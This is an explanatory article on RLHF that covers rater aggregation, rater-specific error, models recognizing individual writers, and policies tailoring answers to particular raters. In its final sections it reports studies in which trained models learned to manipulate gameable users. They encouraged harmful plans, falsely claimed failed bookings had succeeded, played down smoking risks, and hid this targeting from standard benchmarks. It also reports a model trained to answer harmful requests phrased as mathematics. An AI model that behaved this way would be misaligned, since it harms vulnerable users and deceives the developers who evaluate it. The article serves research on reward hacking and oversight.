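# Aggregating, rotating and randomly assigning raters so that a trained model cannot fit any one of them

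## How human ratings train a model, and what fitting a rater means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can specify in advance, such as tact, clarity, or knowing when to refuse a request. The people who judge are called raters, though papers also call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. Sometimes another language model judges the responses instead.

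A well-known weakness of the method is that it reinforces whatever raters score highly, and raters sometimes score a response highly for reasons unrelated to its merit, such as its length, its agreement with them, or a link to a web page that does not exist. Under enough training pressure, a model can learn to please the particular people who rate it. To counter this, researchers have proposed that developers hide from the training process who rated what, assign raters at random, combine several raters' scores by a rule that a single odd score cannot swing, or give more weight to raters with a record of accuracy. How much any of these can help depends on how a rater's judgment changes the model and which errors come with that change.

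### The training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard three-stage pipeline for an audience of statisticians. The pipeline begins with a model trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. Developers then fine-tune this model to imitate good responses that people have written to prompts. But ideal responses are slow and expensive to write, and for something like politeness no single correct response exists.

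So the next stage requires less work from people. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, a judgment called a comparison. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on several models. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. Developers use many comparisons to build a reward model, a network that predicts how a rater would judge a response. Usually they take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

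Developers then train the policy, the model that will eventually talk to users. It writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well. Raters take no part in this step, so the policy trains against a prediction of their judgment and can produce responses unlike any they saw. Developers therefore add a penalty, called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, that grows as the policy's behaviour departs from that of the reference model it started as. Some also collect new ratings during training. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh comparisons.

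Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method, does not use a separate reward model. Under the KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Developers can invert this formula to compute a reward from how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does, so they can train the policy directly on the comparisons.

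Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of this late phase of training, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is right. Raters matter for tasks that a program can't check.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how a rater's choice depends on the two responses. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

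P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between them. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and about 95% with a gap of 3. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices in the data as closely as possible. Because the probabilities depend only on the gap, adding ten points to every score leaves them unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others.

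The formula predicts real raters' choices fairly well. When Bai and colleagues compared their reward model's predictions with crowdworkers' choices on comparisons held out of training, a model trained only on the helpfulness data followed the logistic curve closely. But this test doesn't measure whether the workers chose the better response. They often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, and a reward model can predict that preference very accurately.

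The formula also ignores who made the comparison. It gives each response one score, the same for everybody, and the usual practice treats disagreement as noise around that score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, work out what such a fit does when raters really do disagree. With unlimited data and no constraint on the reward model, it ranks responses by the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, an old voting rule that favours responses many people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. DPO has the same problem, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes, because it removes the explicit reward model without settling whose preferences count. Some preferences also fit no set of scores. For example, people can prefer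 a to b, b to c, and c to a, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists among the violations of the model.

### Quality, shared error and rater-specific error

It helps to split a rating into three parts:

rating of response i by rater j = quality(i) + shared error(i) + rater-specific error(i, j)

A rater's score for a response can be treated as the sum of quality, shared error and rater-specific error. Quality is the score the response deserves. Shared error is a misjudgment that many or all raters in the pool make about the same response, as when everyone mistakes length for thoroughness. Rater-specific error is peculiar to one person and independent of the others' errors, as when one rater strongly dislikes bullet points or another is tired. A comparison of two responses records only which one has the larger sum.

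A bias that raters share affects training very differently from one rater's departure from it. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves this for a simple case in which each rater favours some visible feature of a response, such as its length, by a different amount. If raters favour longer responses on average, those responses win more often, and the policy can learn the preference as if it were quality. A policy that never sees who is judging has no way to express how far each rater departs from that average.

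Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with simulated raters supports this. Sixty raters voted on pairs of responses, each signed with a first name that signalled a gender and a race. The researchers had given the raters an average bias on both. Plain DPO raised the share of responses the policy signed with women's names from about half to about 96%. The researchers then trained corrected versions. One estimated a single bias for the whole pool. Another also estimated how each rater differed from it, and the estimated biases correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 and 0.98. But the two policies differed by only about 0.01 in how often they used the favoured names.

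Evidence from real raters is harder to interpret. In MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 raters judged each comparison, the raters favoured longer responses, and DPO lengthened a small model's answers from about 289 to 385 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some of the preference for length may be justified, since longer answers are sometimes better, but more comparisons from the same raters would not show how much. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that comparisons can show how raters' biases differ from one another but not how much bias they all share, because a feature that makes responses better and a feature that every rater overvalues by the same amount produce identical data. They consider where to draw the line between the two a normative choice.

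Raters also differ in how they use a numerical scale, a difference that comparisons mostly remove. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) studied 1,394 people in PRISM who had scored responses from 0 to 100. They had different baselines, and some spread their scores more widely than others. Fitting a separate line for each person, with its baseline and slope pulled toward the population average, predicted that person's other scores with 8.6% less error than one line for everybody. The share of comparisons that the reward model got right did not change, because a generous rater is generous to both responses in a pair. But when different people score different responses, a response can score higher just because its rater was generous.

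A deeper objection to the split is that it assumes each rater has a stable judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often produce an answer on the spot without holding an opinion. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. If inconsistency were noise centred on the truth, removing those raters should have moved the averages far less. So it seems unsafe to assume that rater-specific errors are equally likely in every direction.

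### What it means to fit a rater

Training fits a rater when it makes the policy better at earning that rater's approval without making its responses better. The result of Ferrara and colleagues suggests that the policy does not learn rater-specific error so long as raters contribute in similar amounts, the policy has no information about who is judging, and individual errors roughly cancel, but each of these conditions can fail.

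When a few raters supply most of the comparisons, the reward model learns their habits. The usual fit weights every comparison equally, so a rater's quirks influence the model in proportion to the number of comparisons they supply. In an early case, Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of their data. The researchers chose whom to keep by the quality of the workers' writing. They did not screen for agreement on the comparisons, and when they measured it afterwards, the workers and Anthropic's own researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. They also tested for overfitting by splitting the data in half, training a reward model on each half, then training a policy against one and scoring it with the other. The two reward models' scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Since both halves came from the same pool, both reward models could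 have learned a habit of its busiest members, and the test would miss it.

A modest quirk in one rater can noticeably change the trained model. Suppose one rater supplies a fifth of the comparisons and picks the response with bullet points 65% of the time, while everyone else is indifferent. The pooled preference for bullet points is then 53%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the same shift, from 0.50 to 0.53, for a different cause, raters whose judgment changes under distressing work. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 53% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. At λ = 0.1, even odds become about 77 to 23, and at λ = 0.05 about 92 to 8. These values are illustrative and have not been measured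 on real raters.

A policy can also adapt to a particular rater if the prompt or conversation contains a rater cue, meaning anything that reveals who the rater is or what kind of person they are. Such cues are easy to find. In the Anthropic project, the same worker wrote the message and then chose between the two replies, so the reward model and the policy both read text that reflected the worker's spelling, interests and opinions. A reward model can then learn that a certain kind of prompt goes with a preference for a certain kind of answer, and the policy can give that answer only on those prompts. The proof that rater-specific error cannot reach the policy no longer applies, because the prompt now contains information about the rater. The policy could use the same ability to manipulate particular users after release.

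Even with equal workloads and no cues, training can drift toward whoever is easiest to please. Suppose three raters in ten choose the flattering response 80% of the time and the other seven have no preference. The pool as a whole then chooses flattery 59% of the time, and the policy moves toward flattery because the indifferent majority does nothing to offset the minority's preference. A dissenting group may not stop this drift either. In the simulation by Ferrara and colleagues, a third of the raters leaned against the race-coded names that the pool favoured on average. Their votes weakened the signal, but plain DPO still pushed the policy to use those names about 99% of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer their version of the mechanism as a hypothesis to test, and how far it operates among real raters remains open.

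### Five raters and three exploits

In an invented example, five raters score responses out of ten, and each gives an honest response a 6. The policy also finds three exploits, which are features that raise a response's rating without making it better. The three responses that use them are all worse than the honest one.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
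| Honest | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploit A | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Exploit B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The example uses scores because, in a comparison, both the 5.5 and the 1 would count simply as losses to the honest response.

Exploit A fools only Rater 1. Raters 2 to 5 rate the response just below the honest one, so if they are right, Rater 1 has overrated it by 4.5 points, which is rater-specific error. A policy gains most from Exploit A when Rater 1 is judging and the policy can detect this.

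Exploit B fools three of the five raters, while the other two recognize it and give it much lower scores. If those two are right, the other three scores are all seven points too high. This is shared error by the definition above, even though only some of the pool shares it. Real pools probably contain many such groups of raters with the same background or job training.

Exploit C fools every rater. Its response is worse than the honest one only because the example stipulates it, and a response that deserved an 8 would have received the same five scores.

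## How models learn to recognize who wrote or rated an example

To treat one rater differently, a model must be able to tell that rater from the others, but it doesn't need to be given the rater's identity. People write and choose in distinctive ways, and a network trained on their work can learn these patterns along with the task. Researchers first measured this on datasets written by crowdworkers, before RLHF was widely used.

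### Habits that many workers share

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build datasets for it, researchers showed workers a sentence, called the premise, and asked them to write three more, called hypotheses: one that must be true if the premise is, one that might be true, and one that cannot be. The correct label for a hypothesis should therefore depend on both sentences. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it correctly labeled about 67% of them in the SNLI dataset and about 53% in MultiNLI. Always guessing the most common label would be right about 35% of the time.

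The workers had taken shortcuts. They often wrote a contradiction by adding a word like "nobody" or "never", and a hypothesis that was only possibly true by adding a purpose. The SNLI guidelines probably encouraged some of this. Their sample premise had two dogs running through a field, and the hypothesis that followed from it mentioned animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" were later among the words most typical of the entailment label. Gururangan and colleagues call such regularities annotation artifacts.

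Stronger models that read both sentences relied on the artifacts too. One scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set but 72.7% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had missed. Deleting the easy items may not help, because if developers drop every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

Reward models have the same weakness. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that in every mathematics item of RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the better response put its final answer in a box and the worse one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces similar biases to the training data of widely used reward models. Further training on examples built to counter these biases reduced the models' miscalibration by only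 6.9% on average.

Artifacts like these come from the task's design or from shortcuts that many workers find independently. They reveal the label but not which worker produced it.

### Habits of individual writers

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for habits specific to individual writers. They used MultiNLI (MNLI), OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which all recorded who wrote each example. Workers wrote OpenBookQA's multiple-choice questions from a given scientific fact, and CommonsenseQA's questions link two everyday concepts. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, at the time one of the strongest language models for such tasks, on each dataset.

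| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Writers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Share written by the five most productive | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Accuracy without the writer's identifier | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with the identifier | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Recognition of the most productive writers (F1) | below 0.5 | 0.8 for the top writer | 0.76 to 0.91 |
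| Change in accuracy on five unseen small contributors, in points | −4.6 to +2.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

The researchers first put the writer's identifier at the start of every example. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). Knowing who wrote a question can therefore help a model answer it, even though the identifier contains no information about science or common sense.

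They then removed the identifier and trained BERT to name the writer from the text, choosing among the five most productive writers and "other". They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with the share of its attributions to that writer that are correct. The model recognized all five writers well on CommonsenseQA but did poorly on MNLI, even though MNLI's top writer had produced roughly 38,600 examples, about twenty times as many as CommonsenseQA's. So a large number of examples does not by itself make a writer recognizable. A writer's share of the data probably matters more, partly because F1 tends to be lower for rarer classes. The kind of text may also matter, since an MNLI hypothesis is a single sentence written to fit a premise.

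The researchers also tested the models on examples by people whose work was not in the training data. In each dataset they picked five groups of five people who had written few examples, held out everything each group had written, and compared the model's accuracy on it with its accuracy on a random sample of the same size. On OpenBookQA the model did worse on all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On the other two datasets it did better on some groups and worse on others, and on CommonsenseQA the differences varied a lot between runs.

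A drop in accuracy on unseen writers' examples might only mean that those people wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out each of the five most productive writers in turn, then moved 10%, 20% and 30% of that person's examples into the training set while removing the same number of other examples. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose quickly by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which should not have happened if the questions were simply hard, but it barely moved on MNLI. This is good evidence that the models were learning about individual writers as well as the tasks, but only for the biggest contributors. The largest drops were among small contributors, and the researchers did not repeat the check on them. They recommended having different people write the training and test sets.

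### Raters who also write

Geva's workers wrote the examples, whereas an RLHF rater may only choose between responses. How well the findings apply to RLHF depends mostly on whether the rater also writes something that the reward model reads.

In the Anthropic project, workers also wrote the prompts. Bai and colleagues report about four comparisons per conversation, so by the last one the reward model usually received several of that worker's messages as input. The researchers also discouraged repetition and thought that workers who had done the task many times might have drifted toward "more esoteric interactions". If so, the workers who contributed most may also have been the easiest to recognize.

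Messages to chatbots are short, and it isn't obvious that they identify anyone. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations. WildChat provided about 172,500 conversations between some 25,000 people and OpenAI's models, with a median of 45 words from the user. SWE-Chat provided about 4,000 conversations between 146 developers and coding assistants. The researchers sorted each dataset by date and treated the most recent quarter of the conversations as anonymous. They turned every conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Their simplest attack attributed each anonymous conversation to the author of the nearest earlier one.

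They set the threshold for a match so that no more than 10% of the people with no earlier conversations were wrongly linked to somebody. At that setting, the attacks correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the returning SWE-Chat users and up to 10% of the returning WildChat users, compared with at most 5% and 1%, respectively, for random guessing. The SWE-Chat figure comes from only about 30 people. One correct link was enough to count someone as identified, so the share of conversations attributed correctly could be much lower.

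The researchers could also group conversations by author without knowing who the authors were. On a scale where 1 means perfect grouping, they scored between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.1 to 0.3 for naive baselines. A record of one rater's choices can likewise be informative even if nobody knows the rater's name.

Pham and colleagues built their attacks to match people, whereas a reward model is trained only to predict choices, so it will learn to tell writers apart only as far as that improves its predictions. But it can draw on an ability that has become strong in the largest models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who had written it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference.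 Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. A peer review is a judgment in prose, much like the written reason a rater might attach to a choice.

Models pick up personal traits as well as names. When Fable 5.2 identified one reviewer for *Nature Sustainability*, it cited the reviewer's description of their own field, British spelling, and syntax that seemed faintly non-native. Details like these would place a rater in a group even if the model had never encountered that person. People may not notice them. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), researchers guessing who wrote anonymized papers were right 11% of the time on their first guess, while language models were right 42% of the time under the same conditions. A developer who finds nothing identifying in a set of prompts therefore has little evidence that a model couldn't tell who wrote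 them.

Fable 5.2 recognized people much more often when it had probably seen more of their writing. On Reddit, it named the account behind 2% of comments from people who had been inactive in that forum over the previous year, and 69% for people with more than 500 posts and comments there. Desai and colleagues also asked it to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer for none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. The model also recognized authors more often from longer texts, naming the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

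Most paid raters have probably published little under a name that a model could connect with their work, so a model is unlikely to be able to name them from its pretraining data. But a rater who has written thousands of prompts for the preference data may be as recognizable to the reward model trained on it as a prolific Reddit user is to a large language model. Desai and colleagues did not test this, and the analogy is limited because a reward model is usually trained on its data only once.

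### Raters who only choose

Many raters only choose between responses to somebody else's prompt. The reward model's input then contains no text by the rater, and the rater's choice is what the model has to predict. The model can identify the rater only if something else in the input is linked to them, for instance if one person always receives the medical questions.

A single choice also reveals very little about the person who made it. The rater in the earlier example has a 65% preference for bullet points and supplies a fifth of the comparisons. Someone who knew that one person had made a batch of such choices would need about 95 of them, on average, to be 95% sure that the person was this rater. They could not identify the rater this way without knowing which choices came from the same person.

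When a dataset does record who made each comparison, developers can build the rater into the reward model. The simplest way, which Liu and colleagues describe, adds one number per rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater j prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_j (r(a) − r(b))))

A rater with a large β_j nearly always picks the response with the higher common score, and a rater whose β_j is zero picks at random. β_j measures only how closely a rater follows the common ranking, so it cannot represent a different taste. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates something similar from the choices of chat users, who see one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. It treats how often a user picks the stronger model's response as evidence of how attentive that user is.

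To represent taste, newer methods give each rater a list of weights. In low-rank reward modeling, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) sets out, a network learns a small number K of basic reward functions that all raters share. One might favour brief answers and another cautious ones, although nothing guarantees that they will be so easy to interpret. Rater n has K weights, and the reward for that rater is the weighted sum:

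R_n = w_n1 v_1 + w_n2 v_2 + … + w_nK v_K

Training fits the functions v and all the raters' weights together, using comparisons labeled with the raters' identities. For a new rater, a few comparisons are enough to estimate the K weights, since v is already learned. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the same weighted sum. *CoPL* (2025) describes the more general approach of representing each user with a learned embedding.

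These methods show that a reward model can represent a rater compactly, but most of them need to be told who the rater is. Personalized reward models generally require a persistent user identifier or a log of past interactions (*Personalized RewardBench*, 2026). *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward function without an identifier, from a few of their choices placed in its input. The model would still need to see several choices by the same person together.

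Evidence from human raters suggests that knowing the rater helps prediction only modestly. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) used labels for offensiveness or irony from people who had not written the social media posts they rated. They learned a vector for each person, added it to the vector that represents the text, and predicted that person's labels. Compared with an ordinary model trained on majority labels, this raised F1 (out of 100) from 66.8 to 69.7 on one set of tweets about politics and the pandemic, from 68.6 to 71.1 on a second set of tweets, and from 58.6 to 59.7 on irony, where the gain is within the variation between runs. A model with a separate output layer for each person did worse than the ordinary model on all three, which the researchers attribute to people who supplied too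 few labels to train their own layer.

The gains of 1 to 3 points are similar to those Geva and colleagues got from identifiers, although the measures differ. Knowing the person seems to help about as much when people only label examples as when they write them. But Geva's models could often identify the writer from the text, and a model that sees only other people's posts cannot identify the rater that way. Raters may also be less consistent than a fixed vector can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues found preference data to be quite inconsistent, and if Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that distressing work changes a rater's judgment, the same person could look like two different raters a month apart.

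Seemingly harmless information can act as a proxy for a rater's identity. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) reports that people's answers to background survey questions predicted their race and gender much better than chance. So a dataset that omits raters' names and demographic details but keeps their survey answers still gives a model much of what it would need to learn the preferences of particular groups. Raters' written explanations of their choices give a model more to learn from. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes training models to imitate individual annotators' explanations, and warns that this may exaggerate the features that make a person recognizable.

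### Why a few busy raters make recognition pay

Learning a rater's habits improves a model's fit more when that rater supplies more of the data. The roughly 20 busiest workers in the Anthropic project each supplied, on average, about 4% of the data collected before the researchers chose whom to keep. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a far less concentrated dataset with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They completed a median of 26 conversations and 67 comparisons each, and the busiest completed 249 conversations, so nobody can have supplied much more than half a percent of the conversations.

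It is hard to find out which pattern is typical of the leading models. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular ones, and that outsiders cannot check the results against the instructions raters received because industrial RLHF is closed. It is just as hard for outsiders to check each rater's share of the data.

In the same invented example, a reward model that cannot identify the rater has nearly one bit of uncertainty about a choice between a response with bullet points and one without. If the rater with the 65% preference supplies a fifth of the comparisons, recognizing that rater reduces the model's average uncertainty by about 0.011 bits. If the rater supplies only 1%, the reduction is about 0.0007 bits, some sixteen times smaller. Training rewards the model in proportion to these reductions, so the training signal for recognizing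 the rater is much stronger in the first case, which also provides many more examples to learn from. Even the larger reduction is only about 1% of the uncertainty in the choice, so one rater's mild preference gives a weak incentive. Recognition would reduce uncertainty much more where raters have strong and opposite tastes.

Spreading the work over thousands of people removes most of the benefit of recognizing any one of them, but a model can still benefit from recognizing a group. If a fifth of the comparisons come from people who share both a habit and some visible trait, such as a dialect or a profession, then recognizing the trait helps the model as much as recognizing one person who supplies a fifth of the data. A model that can infer a reviewer's field and country from a page of prose may well find such traits in the prompts that raters write.

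## How a model can tailor its answers to particular raters

Combining many raters' judgments keeps a model from fitting one rater's habits only if the model cannot distinguish that rater from the rest. When the prompt or conversation contains clues about who will rate the answer, the model is in effect trained on a separate average reward for each kind of rater it can distinguish. An exploit that would fail with the whole pool can then earn high reward from a few raters.

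### What a rater cue changes

Let x be the prompt, y a response and z the cue. For a policy that sees z, the reward of a response is the average rating from the raters who come with that cue:

R(y, x, z) = average of rating(y, j) over the raters j who come with prompt x and cue z

In the ideal policy's factor, e^(R/λ), R becomes the average reward from raters who come with the same cue, instead of the pooled reward. Rater-specific errors can cancel if every rater comes with the same cue, because the average then covers the whole pool. But if one rater comes with a cue that nobody else has, the average covers only that person, however many others the developer has hired.

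Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 conversations and each person rates their own. An honest response earns 0 from everyone. An exploit earns +1 from the 2% of people who are gameable, meaning that a harmful answer can win their approval, and −1 from everyone else. A cue appears with 90% of the gameable people and 1% of the others.

| Who receives the exploit | Gameable people | Others | Average reward |
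|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 9,800 | −0.96 |
| People with the cue | 180 | 98 | +0.295 |
| People without the cue | 20 | 9,702 | −0.996 |

A policy that cannot see the cue loses an average of 0.96 per conversation by using the exploit, so it does not learn to do so. But 65% of people with the cue are gameable, so a policy that sees the cue gains on average by using the exploit on everyone who has it. It would use the exploit in 278 of 10,000 conversations and behave well in the rest. The average reward over all conversations would rise by only 0.008, which a developer could easily miss. Recruiting a hundred times as many people would leave the last column of the table unchanged.

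The other people outnumber the gameable ones 49 to 1, so the exploit gains more than it loses only if the cue is more than 49 times as common among the gameable. A cue that appeared with 2% of the others instead of 1% would fail. The cue can be weaker if the others mind the exploit less. If the exploit lost only 0.1 with them, say because they found flattery mildly annoying, a cue five times as common among the gameable would be enough.

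The result also depends on how often the reference model uses the exploit. If it does so in 0.1% of conversations with the cue, the ideal policy uses the exploit in about 2% of them at λ = 0.1 and about 27% at λ = 0.05. A weak incentive may therefore not be enough to make a model use an exploit often if the reference model rarely uses it.

### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy would learn to target gameable people in this way. They focused mainly on users, whose thumbs up and thumbs down companies can collect for free. Language models played all the users.

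The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round it replied to a batch of simulated users, and a language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the policy on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which works with examples labeled good or bad and doesn't require comparisons between replies. Then they repeated the process with the updated policy.

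At first, every user was gameable, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In a therapy setting, the model told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling medicine from her workplace was borrowing against her future winnings. In a booking setting where the booking tool always failed, it claimed the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It played down the risks of things like smoking to people who were considering them, and it agreed with extreme political views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved the same way.

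Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so the researchers then mixed gameable users with others who rated sensibly. Each conversation opened with notes about the user, similar to a chatbot's memory of past conversations. A gameable user's notes implied that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' notes implied independence. Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful plans and to give everyone else appropriate advice. When two users differed only in their character traits, it encouraged one user's harmful plans but not the other's.

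Further runs, with equal numbers of gameable and other users, show how little the policy needs:

- When the only difference was the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the policy learned to target faster than it had from the notes on gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful.
- When they removed the notes and made the two kinds of message hard to tell apart, the policy struggled to separate the users after one message but had no trouble after two turns.
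- When the openings were identical, it could learn a user's type only by talking to them. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Williams and colleagues expect those last two rates to depend on how many users are gameable, since a policy that can't tell whether a user is gameable has to act on the probability that they are. The table uses the same calculation.

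Standard tests, two for sycophancy and one for toxicity, mostly did not detect the change, and many of the trained models' scores were no worse than before training. For the model trained with 2% gameable users, the difference from the original model disappeared. A narrowly targeted policy looks normal on a general benchmark because the benchmark doesn't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

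The countermeasures helped only partly. Adding examples from safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often reduced harmful behaviour, though none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed the filter.

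The researchers concede that parts of the set-up are artificial, such as a booking tool that never works, and they ran no experiments with real users. They argue that the experiment is still relevant because targeting requires only a small minority of people who reward harmful answers. It seems plausible that such people exist, but the experiment does not show how many there are or how clearly their messages would identify them.

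Williams and colleagues are more optimistic about paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it and so can learn only the exploits that work on average across the pool. They make an exception for raters who converse with the model, as in the Anthropic project. This large exception also covers Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, because the person who votes also typed the prompt. A developer can avoid the problem by having someone other than the user judge the responses.

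### Later evidence on targeting

The closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), had a mixed result. The researchers objected that the earlier study had covered few models and that most of its settings contained only gameable users. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of the therapy, advice and political settings, with half the users gameable and language models again simulating the ratings. They measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to gameable users than to the others.

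Larger models targeted gameable users less in the therapy setting (the rank correlation with size was −0.84) but more in the advice and political settings (+0.81 and +0.72). To find the cause of the reversal, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. The therapy prompts cast the model as a therapist and described the user's vulnerability outright, whereas in the advice setting the model had to infer it from how much the user's message sought validation. Larger models seemed to be cautious when the vulnerability was described explicitly, but to exploit it when they inferred it from the user's tone.

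This fits with the finding that favourite colours were easier to learn from than notes about gullibility. It also suggests that a developer who deletes the notes about a person as a precaution, but keeps that person's messages, may be removing the only cue that made the model careful.

Safety training also gave some protection. Two models of about 7 billion parameters that had no safety training targeted gameable therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of their size showed little or no targeting. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the limited targeting partly to their training method, GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and so mostly reinforces things the model already tends to say. The KTO procedure instead selected the best and worst ten of 160 conversations, so one unlikely harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored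 well. With 2% gameable users, about three of the 160 conversations would involve one, and if the exploit put all three at the top, they would be three of the ten good examples.

The follow-up supports the basic mechanism, but it did not test whether GRPO would find a group as small as 2%. Each run used only 600 training prompts, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading models. The simulated ratings may also be unreliable, because a second language model agreed poorly with the one that produced them.

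Other work shows that a recent model easily learns to change its behaviour in response to a cue when its reward depends on that cue. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a reward for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems and a penalty for answering the same requests phrased plainly. After 60 training steps, the rate of harmful answers to new requests phrased as mathematics had risen from 8% to 82%, while the rate for plain requests had barely changed. Models first trained to follow a written set of principles learned the behaviour more slowly but reached about the same rate. In this experiment the cue was a style of prompt and gave no information about the rater.

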